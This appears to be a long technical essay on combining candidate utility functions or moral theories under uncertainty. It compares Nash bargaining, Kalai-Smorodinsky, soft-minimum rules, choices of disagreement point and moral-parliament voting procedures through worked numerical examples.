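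The table for Mining Safari counts a giraffe as 1 on both views, which makes a canary worth 1/4 on Kagan's. We could instead count a canary as 1 on both views, which makes a giraffe worth 4 on Kagan's and changes Kagan's column to 40, 20, 32 and 0. This changes nobody's preferences, but the average and the minimum swap answers because they need a common unit. The average now favours blocking A, and the minimum favours blocking B. The Nash product still favours blocking neither.

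This is a large advantage when the candidates are rival moral theories, which may have no common unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues also use it to argue that a theory can't dominate the decision just because the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

A drawback of the Nash rule is that it can't respond to a real difference in stakes between candidates. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* illustrates this with Alice and Bob dividing a pile of tokens. In the version its readers discuss, there are 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If dividing the tokens is the only thing they can do, Nash bargaining gives them 50 each, which wastes almost half a billion dollars. Together they would do far better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice half the proceeds, but that requires money they both value.

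Candidates that are versions of one goal have a common scale from the familiar cases, even though they can't pay each other in cash. Suppose the agent trusts that scale, and a new opportunity lets each unit spent on C produce 10 units of utility on that scale. The weighted average favours spending all 100 units on C. A soft-minimum agent at β = 0.1 cuts C's budget from 23.7 units to about 5.6, because C now takes much less spending to satisfy. The Nash agent still spends 10 units on C. That is sensible if the factor of ten came from careless measurement, but if the factor is real, the agent is ignoring very useful information.

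Rescaling every candidate to the same spread before averaging also avoids relying on the original units. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this as the main rival to bargaining. Treutlein objects that it can leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal. In his example, two parties get (0, 0) by acting alone and could instead reach (−3, −1), (−1, 3) or (−4, 2). Both sets of utilities already have the same variance, so rescaling changes nothing, and the highest total is at (−1, 3). The first party would refuse that outcome because it gets 0 by acting alone. Under the Nash rule with (0, 0) as the fallback, the parties stay at (0, 0).

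That objection is stronger for cooperation between separate agents, which is Treutlein's subject, than for candidate utility functions inside one agent, because only separate agents can refuse to cooperate. A single agent might reasonably accept a loss of 1 on one reading of its goal for a gain of 3 on another.

### Equal shares of the best attainable gain

Critics have objected to Nash's independence condition since the 1950s. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an objection by Luce and Raiffa, who thought that a change in the best result a party could hope for might reasonably change the bargain, even if nobody would have chosen that result. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions gives a different unique answer for two parties.

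Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that if the options change so that, for every utility one party might get, the most the other can get is higher than before, then the other party shouldn't end up worse off.

The Nash product can violate this. Suppose two candidates with equal credence and a fallback of zero face the options (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). The Nash agent picks (0.75, 0.75). If we add the option (1, 0.7), the second candidate can get more than before at almost any given utility for the first, and never less. But the agent switches to the new option, and the second candidate's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

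Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, every party gets the same fraction of its best attainable gain, and that fraction is as large as possible:

(u − d) / (best attainable u − d) is equal for all parties

In the last example, both candidates rise from 0.75 to about 0.77. In Mining Safari with a fallback of zero, the best attainable values are 20 for Singer's view and 10 for Kagan's. Blocking A gives Singer's view 50% of its best value and Kagan's 100%, blocking B gives them 100% and 50%, and blocking neither gives them 80% each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is therefore to block neither.

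For two parties, this amounts to rescaling every gain to run from 0 to 1 and then maximising the minimum. The strict minimum had favoured blocking A only because it compared the two columns of numbers without rescaling them. Rescaling removes the dependence on units, as the Nash product does, but the other features of a minimum remain. In particular, the solution doesn't depend on the credences. In the well-being example, every candidate could get at most 100, so the solution gives each 33.3.

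Treutlein shows a related problem when two of three parties have the same utility function. The three must divide one unit of surplus between the pair's shared goal and the third party's goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal, as if the pair were one person, while maximizing the Nash product gives two thirds to the shared goal. If an agent expressed credence by giving likelier candidates more delegates, the extra delegates would make no difference under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

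Monotonicity is also more natural to require for people than for candidates, because a person whose opportunities improve may feel cheated by a worse deal. When the agent in the example moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), it gains 0.25 on one reading of its goal and loses 0.05 on the other, which looks like a good trade if the scales are at all comparable.

### Splitting the budget or tossing a coin

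The Nash rule calculates each candidate's expected utility for an option before applying the logarithm. Strangely, this makes the agent indifferent between splitting the budget and holding a lottery that gives all 100 units to A with probability 0.6, to B with probability 0.3 and to C with probability 0.1. Both options give A, B and C expected utilities of 60, 30 and 10.

Nash wrote that a fair bargain between two people might be an agreement to let chance decide which of them gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this use of chance undermines the appeal of Nash bargaining for moral uncertainty. They describe James, a donor torn between poverty relief and animal welfare who feels drawn to splitting the money. They argue that people like James would generally not be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give everything to the winning cause.

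They consider the reply that if many donors toss coins, the total will be split anyway. They answer that this reply uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors, when the theory should first make sense for one person's choice.

Another of their examples shows that the rule may give theories little protection in any single outcome. Act *a* is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in one state of the world, and the reverse in another, with both states equally likely. Act *b* is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in both states. With equal credences in the theories and a fallback of zero, the Nash product is 1.5 for *a* and about 1.41 for *b*, so the agent prefers *a*. Yet whichever state occurs, *a* leaves one theory with 2 and the other with 1, just as *b* does.

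The same order of operations makes the rule violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is separate from Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, an agent that is indifferent between X and Y should stay indifferent when each is mixed into a lottery with the same third option at the same odds. Suppose two candidates, A and B, have equal credence and a fallback of zero. Giving all 100 units to A has a Nash product of zero, as does giving them all to B, so the agent is indifferent between the two. It should then stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with "all to A". But the first mixture is still "all to A", with a product of zero, while the second is a fair coin toss between A and B, with a product of 50, so the agent prefers the coin toss.

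An agent that reconsidered after every toss would therefore never spend the money. Once the coin had come up for A, it would prefer tossing again to giving everything to A. It has to decide on the lottery in advance and stick to the result. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that such agents aren't made irrational or exploitable by giving up the axiom, and connects this defence to updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

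Some choices can't be split. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes a man called George in front of it. If the agent has 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it, their bargaining model produces a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing George. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer an alternative in which the agent takes whichever action the lottery makes most likely, which here means not pushing George. In the well-being example, if the budget were indivisible, the same rule would give all of it to A.

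The more direct remedy is to apply the logarithm to each possible outcome and then take the expectation. Any outcome that leaves a candidate at its fallback then scores minus infinity, so the agent splits the budget and refuses the lottery. The agent also satisfies the independence axiom, because it now maximises the expected value of one fixed function.

But the outcome-by-outcome version sometimes rejects gambles that every candidate prefers. Suppose an agent with two equally likely candidates must choose between 45 for each candidate for certain and a fair coin toss between (90, 10) and (10, 90). The toss has an expected utility of 50 for each candidate, so both prefer it. The ordinary Nash rule also selects the toss, which has a product of 50, compared with 45 for the certain option. Under the outcome-by-outcome version, either result of the toss has a product of 30, so the agent takes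 the certain 45.

No choice of curve avoids this conflict. Treutlein cites a theorem by John Harsanyi: if an agent maximises the expected value of a single utility function and never goes against the candidates' unanimous preferences over lotteries, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. An agent that combines their utilities in any other way must either violate the independence axiom or sometimes go against the candidates' unanimous preferences.

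The soft-minimum's exponential can also be applied either to expected utilities or to the utilities in each outcome. Applying it to expected utilities violates the independence axiom and makes the agent indifferent between its split of 41.6, 34.7 and 23.7 units and a lottery for the whole budget with those percentages as the odds. The agents that Smith and colleagues trained worked roughly this way, since they applied a curved function to their estimates of expected future reward. Applying the exponential to each outcome satisfies the axiom, and at β = 0.1 the split scores 35.7 while the lottery scores 4.7.

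Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that Nash bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the weighted average, partly because of the coin toss. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the comparison open. If the candidates are readings of one goal, and the aim is for every reading to be at least partly satisfied in the actual outcome, the coin toss is a good reason to apply the curve to outcomes instead of expectations.

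## Choosing the disagreement point

When two companies negotiate a merger, the disagreement point is whatever will happen to each of them if the talks fail. This is a matter of fact, even if they argue about it. Candidate utility functions inside one agent do not actually negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this point about moral theories, which "bargain" only metaphorically. There may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever one makes the bargaining rule give satisfactory answers.

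The fallback rules out any option that would leave a candidate below it. It also enters each candidate's marginal weight, p / (u − d), so a candidate with a high fallback ends up with more. In the well-being example, where a unit for one candidate always costs another candidate a unit, each candidate gets its fallback plus a share of what is left:

u = d + p × (100 − D)

Here D is the sum of the three fallbacks. Suppose a standing order sends 40 units to A's programme whenever the agent fails to decide. A then gets those 40 units plus 60% of the remaining 60, for a total of 76.

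| Fallback for A, B, C | Left to bargain over | Final split |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 60, 30, 10 |
| 40, 0, 0 | 60 | 76, 18, 6 |
| 0, 0, 40 | 60 | 36, 18, 46 |
| −100, 0, 0 | 200 | 20, 60, 20 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 0 | 60, 30, 10 |

In the third row, C gets more than A, although A is six times as likely to be the right reading of the goal. In the fourth, A could suffer serious damage if there were no agreement, and it loses two thirds of its budget as a result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a bad enough fallback for a likely candidate can even give a candidate with 1% credence full control of the decision.

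A different fallback can also reverse a choice between two fixed options. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool, which lets donors see how various rules would divide a budget between moral worldviews. One of its developers gave an example in an online discussion. The first worldview cares about suffering everywhere and the second cares only about its own locality, and they have equal weight. The two numbers in each cell are their gains:

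| Option | Gains over the status quo | Product | Gains over the worst outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 and 10 | 20 | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 |
| Y | 4 and 6 | 24 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

Y has the higher product when the fallback is the status quo, but X does when the fallback is the worst possible outcome. That outcome contains immense suffering, so both options are huge improvements according to the first worldview, and the difference of 2 between them barely changes the product. The worldview that gives the most weight to catastrophes therefore loses nearly all its influence over ordinary decisions.

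### Each candidate's worst outcome

One possible fallback gives every candidate the lowest utility it could get from any available option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the anti-utopia point. Different candidates usually get their lowest utility from different options, so there may be no single option that produces this point. No option is worse than this point for any candidate, so the agent never has to rule any out. The agent also needs no information beyond the list of options.

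The trouble is that an option nobody would choose can change the fallback. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker called Abdullah is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
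| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

The rat study is a hopeless application, and it is very plausible that its presence should not affect how Abdullah chooses among the other three. It does affect his choice when the anti-utopia point is the fallback. Suppose his credences are equal, so that we can compare plain products. Without the rat study, the fallback is 10 for the first theory, which counts all animals, and 0 for the second. Eradicating the disease has a product of 5 × 9 = 45, and the other two applications have products of zero. Adding the rat study lowers the first theory's fallback to −50, its utility for that study. Eradicating the disease now has a product of 65 × 9 = 585 and the cash transfers have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, so Abdullah switches to the cash transfers.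 The switch lowers the first theory's utility from 15 to 10.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to take each candidate's worst outcome only from options that have no Pareto improvement. This excludes the rat study, because the leaflets are better on the first theory and equally good on the second. But the remedy is fragile. If the rat study were worth 10.1 on the second theory, no other option would be a Pareto improvement on it, so the fallback would return to −50 and Abdullah would return to the cash transfers.

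Rescaling each theory's utilities before averaging them has the same weakness. If both columns run from 0 to 1, eradicating the disease averages 0.70 and the cash transfers average 0.50 without the rat study. Adding the rat study puts the cash transfers slightly ahead, at 0.93 to 0.91. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the same remedy is available here, so they consider the two approaches roughly tied on this problem.

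### A lottery over favourites

Another fallback is to pick a candidate at random, with probability equal to its credence, and take the option it ranks highest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the random dictator point. It depends only on the candidates' top-ranked options, so adding a terrible option doesn't change it. In Abdullah's case it is a coin toss between the leaflets and the cash transfers, which is worth 15 and 5 under the two theories whether or not the rat study is an option. The Nash rule then selects a lottery with a 7/9 chance of eradicating the disease and a 2/9 chance of the leaflets.

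This fallback assumes that every candidate has one clear favourite. If a candidate is indifferent between two top options but the others assign them very different utilities, the lottery is not well defined. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave that problem open.

A lottery can also leave every candidate worse off than dividing the budget would. Suppose each candidate's utility in the well-being example were the square root of the units spent on it. A lottery for the whole budget would give A, B and C expected utilities of 6, 3 and 1, while dividing the budget 60, 30 and 10 would give them about 7.7, 5.5 and 3.2. Compared with that division, the lottery lowers C's utility by more than two thirds but A's by less than a quarter. Bargaining from the lottery therefore favours A, and the final split is about 69.7, 24.7 and 5.6 units, compared with 60, 30 and 10 if the disagreement point were zero.

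### Doing nothing

Doing nothing has the advantage of being something the agent could actually do, and its value to each candidate doesn't depend on the other options on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention a related proposal, in which the disagreement point is whatever option would be best on non-moral grounds.

But it is often unclear what counts as doing nothing. In the well-being example, it could mean leaving the money unspent, which gives every candidate zero, or repeating last year's spending. If last year 40 units went to A's programme and the rest went unspent, A's programme gets 16 more units under the second interpretation than under the first, although nothing about the meaning of "well-being" justifies the difference.

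The Moral Parliament Tool's developer made a related complaint that anyone who is happy with the default gets disproportionate bargaining power. If the default is to continue on the present course, delegates whose worldview favors that course can oppose any deal that departs far from it. Making the default "no future at all" removes that advantage, but anti-natalists, who believe it is wrong to create people, might prefer this default to almost any deal.

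### Each candidate spends its own share

In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is the outcome in which the representatives spend their shares as their own theories recommend. They make a deal only if each of them prefers it to this outcome.

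Kaczmarek and colleagues think a theory's influence over a budget should be proportional to its credence, so it is entitled to a proportional share before bargaining starts. This gives them a reason for their disagreement point that is independent of the results it produces, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something to adjust until the results look right.

Their "Procreation" case shows why the representatives need to bargain at all. Jane wants to give away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism. She could fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the two theories value her choice at

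- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite initiative, the two initiatives cancel out and both theories score zero, the same as if Jane had done nothing. If all the money goes to bed nets, both theories score 3.

Neither representative would switch to bed nets alone. If only the utilitarian did so, its score would drop from 0 to −3.5, because nothing would offset the contraception money. Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an "Each-We Dilemma", in which each party does what is best by its own standards and together they get a worse result. A binding deal solves the dilemma. The product of the two gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to bed nets.

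The deal is an imagined version of the trades between real people that Ord describes in *Moral Trade*. In these trades, people can exchange goods or services so that each thinks the world is better or their own moral obligations are better satisfied.

The Procreation example is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't show which disagreement point is best. Doing nothing also gives both theories zero, as does a coin toss between their favourite options, and the anti-utopia point gives both −10. Jane buys bed nets with any of these disagreement points, and she would also buy them if she maximised the weighted average.

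The choice of fallback changes the outcome if we raise Jane's credence in total utilitarianism to 0.7. If each theory spends its own share, the result is now worth 4 to total utilitarianism and −4 to the other theory. The utilitarian representative therefore refuses to put everything into bed nets, which is worth only 3 to it. Under Moral Marketplace Theory, the two settle on about 34% for fertility and 66% for bed nets. If doing nothing were the fallback, at least 97% would go to bed nets. The weighted average would give everything to the fertility initiative.

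These marketplace figures use equal exponents for the two gains, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do, so credence affects the result only through the shares. They say the choice of exponents is unimportant for their purposes, but equal exponents make the result depend on how finely we divide the candidates. In the well-being example with the joint programme, bargaining from own shares with equal exponents gives A a utility of 64.5. Splitting A into two identical candidates with credence 0.3 each raises A's utility to 66.3. With credences as exponents, A's utility is 66.6 with or without the split.

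The table shows how the fallback affects the final utilities when the joint programme is available and the exponents are credences:

| Fallback for A, B, C | Final utilities |
|---|---|
| Nothing spent: 0, 0, 0 | 60, 40, 40 |
| Own shares: 60, 30, 10 | 66.6, 33.4, 33.4 |
| Standing order for A: 40, 0, 0 | 76, 24, 24 |

Without the joint programme, the first two fallbacks both lead to 60, 30 and 10 units. They differ when the programme is available because A can threaten to take its 60 units and leave, and the other candidates would lose more from that than A would.

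When a choice involves nothing to divide, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its view, so the fallback is the random dictator point. In Mining Safari, the two tickets are worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to it.

### Why bargains can be rare

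A representative who already has its own share of the money will give some up only if it gains from doing so. Suppose two candidates have favourites that don't affect each other, and each moves one unit of money from its favourite to a shared project. Each gives up one unit of utility and gets back 2r, where r is the shared project's value per unit of money, as a fraction of the favourite's. If r is the same for both, the deal helps them only when the project is more than half as good as their favourites. In Procreation, bed nets were only 30% as good, but the favourites cancelled each other out, so the representatives would lose nothing by both moving the same amount to bed nets.

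The Moral Parliament Tool has been a practical test of this fallback. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* (Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues) defines the tool's Nash bargaining method as the marketplace allocation plus the ability to move to allocations that improve on it. In trials with philanthropic projects, Rethink Priorities found that the marketplace and Nash methods behaved very similarly. The likely reason, according to the tool's developer in the online discussion, was that there was often a project well suited to each worldview, so everyone preferred the default to any change, and true bargains could be "pretty rare". One exception was an exercise about animal welfare, in which the worldviews agreed to move the money for fish to other groups of animals.

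A shortage of bargains isn't necessarily a fault, since the shares should be left alone if they are fair and no deal would improve on them. But it means the Nash product often doesn't change the result, and the agent just divides its budget in proportion to credence. The developer's team could get more compromises by using a neutral zero as the default, but many worldviews would then have preferred their own share of the budget. These are one team's impressions from a particular set of worldviews and projects, with no published count of how often bargains occurred. Candidate versions of one goal should have more in common than rival moral worldviews do, so bargains between them may be more common.

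### Candidates with nothing to gain

If a candidate's gain is zero whatever the agent does, every option has a Nash product of zero and the rule can't rank them. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car and receives a letter asking him to donate the money to save a child's life instead. He is confident in a commonsense morality that permits either choice, but has some credence in Singer's utilitarianism, which requires him to give. The commonsense representative is indifferent between the two choices, so the Singer representative has nothing to offer it.

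Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that if George's credence in Singer's view is 20%, he may give away either all the money or only 20% of it. They like this result because it stops a small credence in a demanding theory from making George's whole life demanding.

Giving 20% fits badly with Nash's conditions, though, because his rule is supposed to take every Pareto improvement, and giving everything is better on one theory and no worse on the other. Perhaps people need some moral freedom, but an agent trying to satisfy several interpretations of one goal has no similar reason to pass up such an improvement. The agent could leave the indifferent candidate out of the product and bargain among the others, provided the outcome scores no lower on the indifferent one.

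A candidate whose fallback is its best possible outcome causes more trouble, because it rules out every option that gives it less. With a fallback of (100, 0, 0), giving any unit to B or C puts A below its fallback, so the agent has to give everything to A. If all three candidates had a fallback of 40 and there were no joint programme, no division of 100 units would give each of them at least 40. The random dictator point, own shares and the anti-utopia point always leave at least one option that puts no candidate below its fallback, but a status quo that the agent can no longer return to may leave none.

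### Threats

Real bargainers have an incentive to make the fallback worse for each other. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, explains how this works under the CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive". It is a rule for parties who can pay each other. With two parties, each receives

½ × (the most they can earn together) + ½ × (its lead in a contest)

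In the hypothetical contest, each party tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Suppose two evenly matched traders can earn $4,000 together, so each receives $2,000. One of them finds a way to cost the other $1,000 without gaining anything itself. Its lead in the contest rises from zero to $1,000, so the payments become $2,500 and $1,500. The trader earns an extra $500 from a threat it never carries out, so each party has a reason to invent more harmful threats.

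The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a list of conditions, so avoiding this result means giving up one of them. Diffractor rejects the condition that having more actions should never leave a party worse off. For example, in the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A sensible opponent will swerve if your car has no steering wheel, but if it has one, they can demand that you swerve some of the time. The extra option therefore leaves you worse off.

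Diffractor tentatively proposes instead a fallback in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing, so nobody chooses a strategy merely because the other side hates it. More precisely, the fallback is a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties may follow a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and none of them would gain by ignoring it. The parties then maximise their total earnings and split the surplus equally.

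Two problems remain open. Most games have many correlated equilibria, some of which are better for one side, and Diffractor has no principled way to pick one. With three or more parties, the split also depends on what each coalition could get on its own, and that depends on whether the parties outside it cooperate or fight one another.

One reader replied that a driver who gets a steering wheel can still adopt a policy of going straight if bargaining fails, so the extra option need not do harm. The reader also noted that parties might change their preferences before bargaining to get a better equilibrium, and suggested using whatever actually happens when talks fail as the disagreement point, but nobody observes this if talks always succeed.

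Candidate utilities can't act strategically against each other unless someone designs them to. The marketplace model comes close to this by giving representatives control of resources. Suppose B's representative could spend its 30 units on wrecking A's programme, and each unit spent this way reduced A's payoff by 4 units. If B threatened to do this, the fallback would move from (60, 30, 10) to (−60, 0, 10). The final split would then be 30, 45 and 25, so A would lose 30 units while B and C gained 15 each, even though C made no threat.

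Kaczmarek and colleagues rule this out by having each representative spend its share as its theory recommends. In Procreation, this is also the kind of fallback Diffractor wants, because each representative does best by funding its own favourite, whatever the other does.

The anti-utopia point, by contrast, has the effect of a threat even when nobody makes one. If the agent could do something terrible by one candidate's standards, that candidate's fallback drops. The rat study had this effect, and an applicant who wanted Abdullah to choose the cash transfers could have submitted it on purpose.

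### Moral judgements of Nash bargains

When people bargain, an unfair fallback can make the result unfair. If two people with equal weight divide 100 units, and one will have 80 without a deal while the other will have nothing, the Nash rule gives them 90 and 10. This split is Pareto optimal, but many people would object to it.

Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, hold that the ideal moral judgement is whatever rational bargainers would agree to, and that people approximate it with mental shortcuts. *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, a 2026 commentary on that theory by Malter and Metcalfe, reports how participants judged the Nash outcome in two scenarios. Over 80% judged it immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other.

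An unjust starting position is one possible explanation. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, argue that a complete theory of moral judgement must account for whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just, as well as what people would agree to given their alternatives. But the percentages don't establish this, because participants might have objected to the fallback, to how the rule divided the gains, or to treating the matter as a bargain at all. Separating these would require an experiment that changed only the fallback.

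Some evidence also suggests that people take unequal bargaining power into account. Across five experiments, 3,025 American participants judged the same request or refusal less appropriate when it came from the party with less bargaining power. They seemed to accept that a stronger position entitles someone to ask for more.

A majority judgment about two scenarios between people can't settle which disagreement point an agent should use when it combines candidate utility functions that represent different readings of one goal. But it is a reason not to treat a Nash outcome as fair until someone has defended the disagreement point behind it.

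### The fallback and the common zero

The soft-minimum has no disagreement point, but its common zero plays a similar role, since both determine how well served a candidate is considered to be. Adding 10 to all of C's utilities reduces C's budget under the soft-minimum. It changes nothing under the Nash rule, because C's utility at the disagreement point also rises by 10.

Suppose we measure one candidate's utility from a starting point z units higher. In the basic well-being example, this raises the candidate's final budget by (1 − p) × z under the Nash rule. Under the soft-minimum, the increase is two thirds of z at any sharpness, as long as all three candidates still receive something. For z = 40, A gains 16 units under the Nash rule and about 27 under the soft-minimum at β = 0.1. For unlikely candidates, the Nash rule is more sensitive. Raising C's starting point by 10 gives it 9 more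 units under the Nash rule and 6.7 under the soft-minimum. So the soft-minimum does not avoid the problem of choosing a starting point.

Candidate versions of one goal do have a natural disagreement point, because they agree about familiar cases. The agent could use a familiar project as the disagreement point, and the candidates would then bargain only over whether to depart from it. If spending the whole budget on an old project would give each candidate 30, the Nash rule picks a division that gives them 36, 33 and 31. If the old project would give each of them 50, as the joint programme does, no other division would make one candidate better off without making another worse off, so the agent stays with the old project.

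This works only while the old project is still available and the candidates agree about its value. It also makes the agent more conservative the better the old project is.

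## How a moral parliament decides

In a moral parliament, the fallback is whatever the delegates expect to happen if they vote without making a deal. The voting rule therefore sets each delegate's bargaining position, and the method is incomplete until someone chooses that rule.

Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) explained why it seemed necessary. People who don't know which moral theory is right can't simply apply expected utility theory to their uncertainty, because many moral theories deny that we should always maximise expected utility. Even theories that judge acts only by their consequences are hard to combine in this way.

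That first account was brief and informal. A later forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, called the model "under-specified" and asked readers to help formalise it. In 2019 another thread, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, was still asking for a full treatment. A reply pointed to the paper by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, which leaves out voting and keeps only the bargaining. Toby Newberry and Ord set out a voting procedure in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021).

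### Seats, deals and a lottery that never happens

Newberry and Ord's procedure runs as follows:

1. The theories get their seats. With 100 seats, each percentage point of credence is worth one delegate, and finer credences need a larger parliament.
2. The agent puts one or more motions to the parliament. Each is a choice among the options that common sense would take seriously.
3. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to back a compromise.
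4. Each delegate casts one vote per motion. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The agent actually picks the option with the most votes.

The delegates believe that a lottery called *proportional chances voting* will decide the outcome. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, 51 of 100 delegates could ignore the other 49. Under the lottery, each vote adds one percentage point to an option's chance of being chosen, so even a large party has a reason to win over a small one.

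Actually running the lottery would be dangerous, because an option that almost everyone abhors would sometimes win. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine an agent with 0.1% credence in a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent holds a lottery at every step and that theory's delegates always vote for the shutdown, they have a 63% chance of winning at least once in 1,000 steps. Choosing the option with the most votes avoids this. Real legislators would soon notice that no lottery was being held, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates don't.

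In Mining Safari, the delegates' belief in a lottery leads them to compromise. If Singer's view and Kagan's have 50 delegates each, they expect a coin toss between their favourite options, which is worth 15 to Singer's view and 7.5 to Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so all 100 delegates vote for it.

Both sides prefer this compromise to the lottery when Singer's view has between 40 and 60 delegates. With 70, the lottery is worth 17 to Singer's view and 6.5 to the other, so Singer's delegates would refuse to settle for 16. A partial deal would still help both sides. If 60 delegates voted for blocking neither shaft and 40 for blocking B, the lottery would be worth 17.6 to Singer's view and 6.8 to the other. But the agent would then choose the option with the most votes and block neither, which gives Singer's delegates only 16, although the weighted average favours blocking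 B at these credences. If Singer's delegates had known how the agent would count the votes, they could have used their majority to block B and get 20.

The lottery leads to a compromise only if some option is better than the lottery for everyone in the deal. In the well-being example without the joint programme, the delegates are indifferent between the lottery and dividing the budget 60, 30 and 10. If they don't agree on the division, the agent counts 60 votes for A and gives it everything. With the joint programme, they can all gain from the same deal they reach when bargaining from their own shares.

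Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than the weighted average. Suppose option X is worth 10 to one theory and 1 to the other, Y is worth 1 and 10, and a compromise is worth 5 to each. The compromise can never have the highest weighted average, whatever the credences and the exchange rate between the theories. But the lottery doesn't lead delegates to choose it either. With 50 delegates each, the lottery between X and Y is worth 5.5 to both theories, so delegates who maximise expected utility would reject the compromise. With any other division of seats, the lottery is worth more than 5.5 to one of the theories.

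A compromise worth 7 to each side has a much better chance. Both sides prefer it to the lottery whenever each has at least a third of the seats. With these numbers, the weighted average selects the compromise over the same range. The parliament's advantage is that partial deals can extend this range, as they did in Mining Safari.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord's main example is a choice between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Kira's own welfare would be highest with the pork pie and lowest with the curry. She divides her credence between four views:

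| View | Delegates | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count too, but clams hardly do | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare: all animals count, including clams | 10 | Curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Sixty delegates have a strong reason to bargain against the pork pie, and the ten from Animal Welfare also have a strong reason to bargain against the linguine. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, though few would put it first.

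This argument has a gap. On the Human Welfare view, curry is the worst of the three dishes, so any lottery over the dishes is at least as good for its 40 delegates as getting curry for certain. If they consider only this motion, they have no reason to vote for it.

Linguine looks like the easier compromise because it is the Human Welfare delegates' second choice, so they have more reason to accept it. Suppose they rate pork pie at 1, linguine at 0.9 and curry at 0, and the No Pork delegates divide evenly between linguine and curry, the two dishes they permit. Without a deal, the lottery gives pork pie and linguine a 40% chance each and curry 20%, which is worth 0.76 to the Human Welfare delegates. If everyone except the ten Animal Welfare delegates agreed on linguine, the lottery would be worth 0.81 to them.

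Without any deals, the result depends on the 20 No Pork delegates, who don't mind whether linguine or curry wins. If they all vote for linguine, it wins with 50 votes. If they all vote for curry, pork pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others, and Kira eats the dish that 60 delegates consider impermissible.

Newberry and Ord's verdict is more convincing if the parliament also decides other issues. One dinner makes little difference to human welfare, so the Human Welfare delegates might trade their votes on it for support on something that matters more to them. Vertebrate Welfare's delegates could make a similar trade, since they object to curry only because Kira would enjoy it a little less.

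### A family of rules

With different voting rules, the same 100 delegates can send Kira to any of the three dishes:

| Rule | Equivalent method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest party decides | Follow the likeliest theory | Pork pie |
| Approval voting, without deals | Choose the option most likely to be permissible | Linguine |
| Range voting, with honest scores | Weighted average | Probably curry |

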